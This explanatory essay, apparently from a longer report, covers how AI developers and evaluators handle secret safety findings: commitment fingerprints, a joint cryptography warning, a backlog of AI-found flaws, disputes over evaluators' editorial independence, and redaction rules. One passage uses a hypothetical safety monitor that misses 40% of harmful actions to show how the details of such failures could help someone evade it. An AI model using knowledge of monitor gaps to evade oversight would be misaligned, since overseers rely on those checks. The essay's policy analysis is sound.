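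A reader who holds many companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

Anthropic has also tried using one of its own models to check a draft risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of Claude's conflict of interest. A model can search far more material than a human reviewer in that time, and it might find omissions that someone reading only the report would miss. But Anthropic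 trained the model and chose what it could see, so the model's approval can't replace an outsider's.

### Publishing a fingerprint first

A developer can also commit itself to a finding before publishing it, using the kind of fingerprint that identifies software in an enclave. A standard method called SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 letters and digits. The string begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint, or to recover an unknown text from its fingerprint except by guessing.

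The developer writes down the full finding, adds a long random number and publishes the fingerprint of the whole text somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a public log. When it is safe to reveal the finding, the developer publishes the text and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one published earlier.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose outsiders know that the finding names one of 50 models, one of 200 types of attack and a success rate between 1% and 100% in whole numbers. That leaves only

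50 × 200 × 100 = 1,000,000

possible findings. If outsiders also know the format of the text, an ordinary computer can fingerprint all of them within seconds and see which one matches. A random number of 128 bits makes this hopeless.

A matching fingerprint is strong evidence that the developer had that exact text by that date, so the developer can't later soften the finding or pretend that it knew more at the time than it did. But you can't tell from the fingerprint whether the finding is true or important, because the fingerprint of a catastrophic flaw looks like that of any other text.

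A developer could also cheat by committing to several contradictory findings. It might publish one fingerprint for "the model is safe" and another for "the model is dangerous", then reveal whichever text turned out to be right. A public register that gave every fingerprint a number and a promised date for revealing its text would make this harder, because people would notice any text that was never revealed.

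Fingerprints work better when an outside reader also sees the full text. The reader can check that it matches the published fingerprint and then report how serious the finding is. When the text is published, anyone can confirm that it is the one the reader saw. A developer could also fingerprint each redacted passage separately and release each one when it becomes safe to publish.

### A warning without the details

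On December 5, 2026, the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

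No single company can fix this kind of weakness. Banks, browsers and phones share the same cryptographic methods, and replacing one can take thousands of organisations years. That is too many organisations to warn in secret, so the companies had to say something publicly before the repair was complete. They pointed to standards that still appear sound, which gave defenders something to do without telling attackers which algorithms to study.

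Still, the announcement gave attackers some help by revealing that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Two companies had succeeded separately, so others with strong models may too. This makes long-term secrecy unrealistic and strengthens the case for an early warning. Waiting is also riskier if the weaknesses affect encryption, and not only digital signatures, because someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them later, even after everyone has switched to better methods.

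The lack of detail also made the danger hard to judge. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026) says Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and relays a Financial Times report that a standard used in online finance had survived. System owners also can't tell what to replace first if they don't know which algorithms are weak.

Outsiders had more than the companies' word to rely on. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). It too saw no immediate threat. The agency thus acted as an outside reader and assessed whether the secret finding matters, which a fingerprint can't show.

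### When discovery outruns repair

Private warnings help only if the people who receive them can act on them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. In a critical review of the ledger, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger and have had little time to act on recent reports, but the backlog is still large.

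A backlog undermines the usual deadline. Suppose an AI system reports 100 flaws a week to maintainers who can fix 20 a week, in the order they arrive. With a deadline of 13 weeks, or about 90 days, the maintainers start missing deadlines after about 16 weeks. After a year, 3,900 flaws have passed their deadline but the maintainers have fixed only 1,040, so the researcher would have published

3,900 − 1,040 = 2,860

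flaws that still had no fix.

Extending the deadline would avoid publishing unrepaired flaws, but it would also give attackers with similar AI systems more time to find them. A developer can do more by checking its reports carefully, sending the most serious first and including a tested fix with each. It could also pay maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. If it keeps finding flaws much faster than anyone can repair them, it mostly adds to a store of dangerous information that it has to protect.

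### The dispute over what evaluators publish

Developers can use the same arguments for secrecy to hide poor results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in October, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies sought this control until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

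The companies had real concerns, mainly that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious people, and that details of the company's training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

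The same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, rivals would like to know how much AI speeds up a company's research, but that information is also central to judging how quickly the risks are growing. When Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence on this question, it said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, a commercial reason or both.

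The proposed restrictions also have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a manager is in the room. If a ban on working at two companies at once applied to whole evaluation organisations, it could prevent comparisons between companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment, which allowed METR to state that, apart from cuts noted in the report, none of the four had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

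Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. A week later, however, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had held a veto over their review, although METR had been reviewing its reports for a year. The reviewers had started under older terms and expected different ones in future. Stan also describes a less restrictive contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without a company's consent.

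On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team had six members, and Anthropic could require cuts to certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

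### Separating hazards from embarrassments

A single sentence can contain both information that is dangerous to publish and information that mainly embarrasses the developer. Suppose an evaluator writes that a developer's monitor missed 40% of harmful actions, and explains which actions it missed and why. The explanation would help someone evade the monitor, which is a good reason to withhold it. The 40% figure is mainly embarrassing. It might encourage an attacker to try, but it doesn't show the attacker how. Customers and regulators also need to know it, so a fair redaction would remove the explanation and keep the figure.

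The developer should not decide alone what to disclose. It knows better than anyone what would help a rival or an attacker, but it also benefits from hiding its failures. The evaluator has less reason to protect the developer, but it may not recognise that an innocent-looking detail is dangerous, and it may go easy on a developer it depends on for invitations to test. Government specialists can judge weapons information that nobody else may lawfully see, but governments have their own interests. An intelligence agency, for example, may prefer to keep a software flaw secret in order to exploit it.

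It makes more sense to let the reason for a cut determine who decides on it. A government body with the right expertise could review claims that a passage would help someone cause serious harm, much as STREAM proposes for biology tests. A neutral arbitrator could review claims about trade secrets, as judges do when they read disputed documents in private. Neither should accept damage to the developer's reputation as a reason. Approved cuts could expire after a fixed period, such as a year, unless the developer showed that the passage was still dangerous or commercially valuable.

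The passage should stay private while a dispute continues, because the developer can release it later but nobody can withdraw hazardous information once it is public. The evaluator should be free to publish everything else immediately, including its overall conclusion, the developer's stated reason for cutting the passage, and whether the missing passage makes the model look safer or more dangerous. Otherwise the developer could release the model before anyone outside learned of the dispute.
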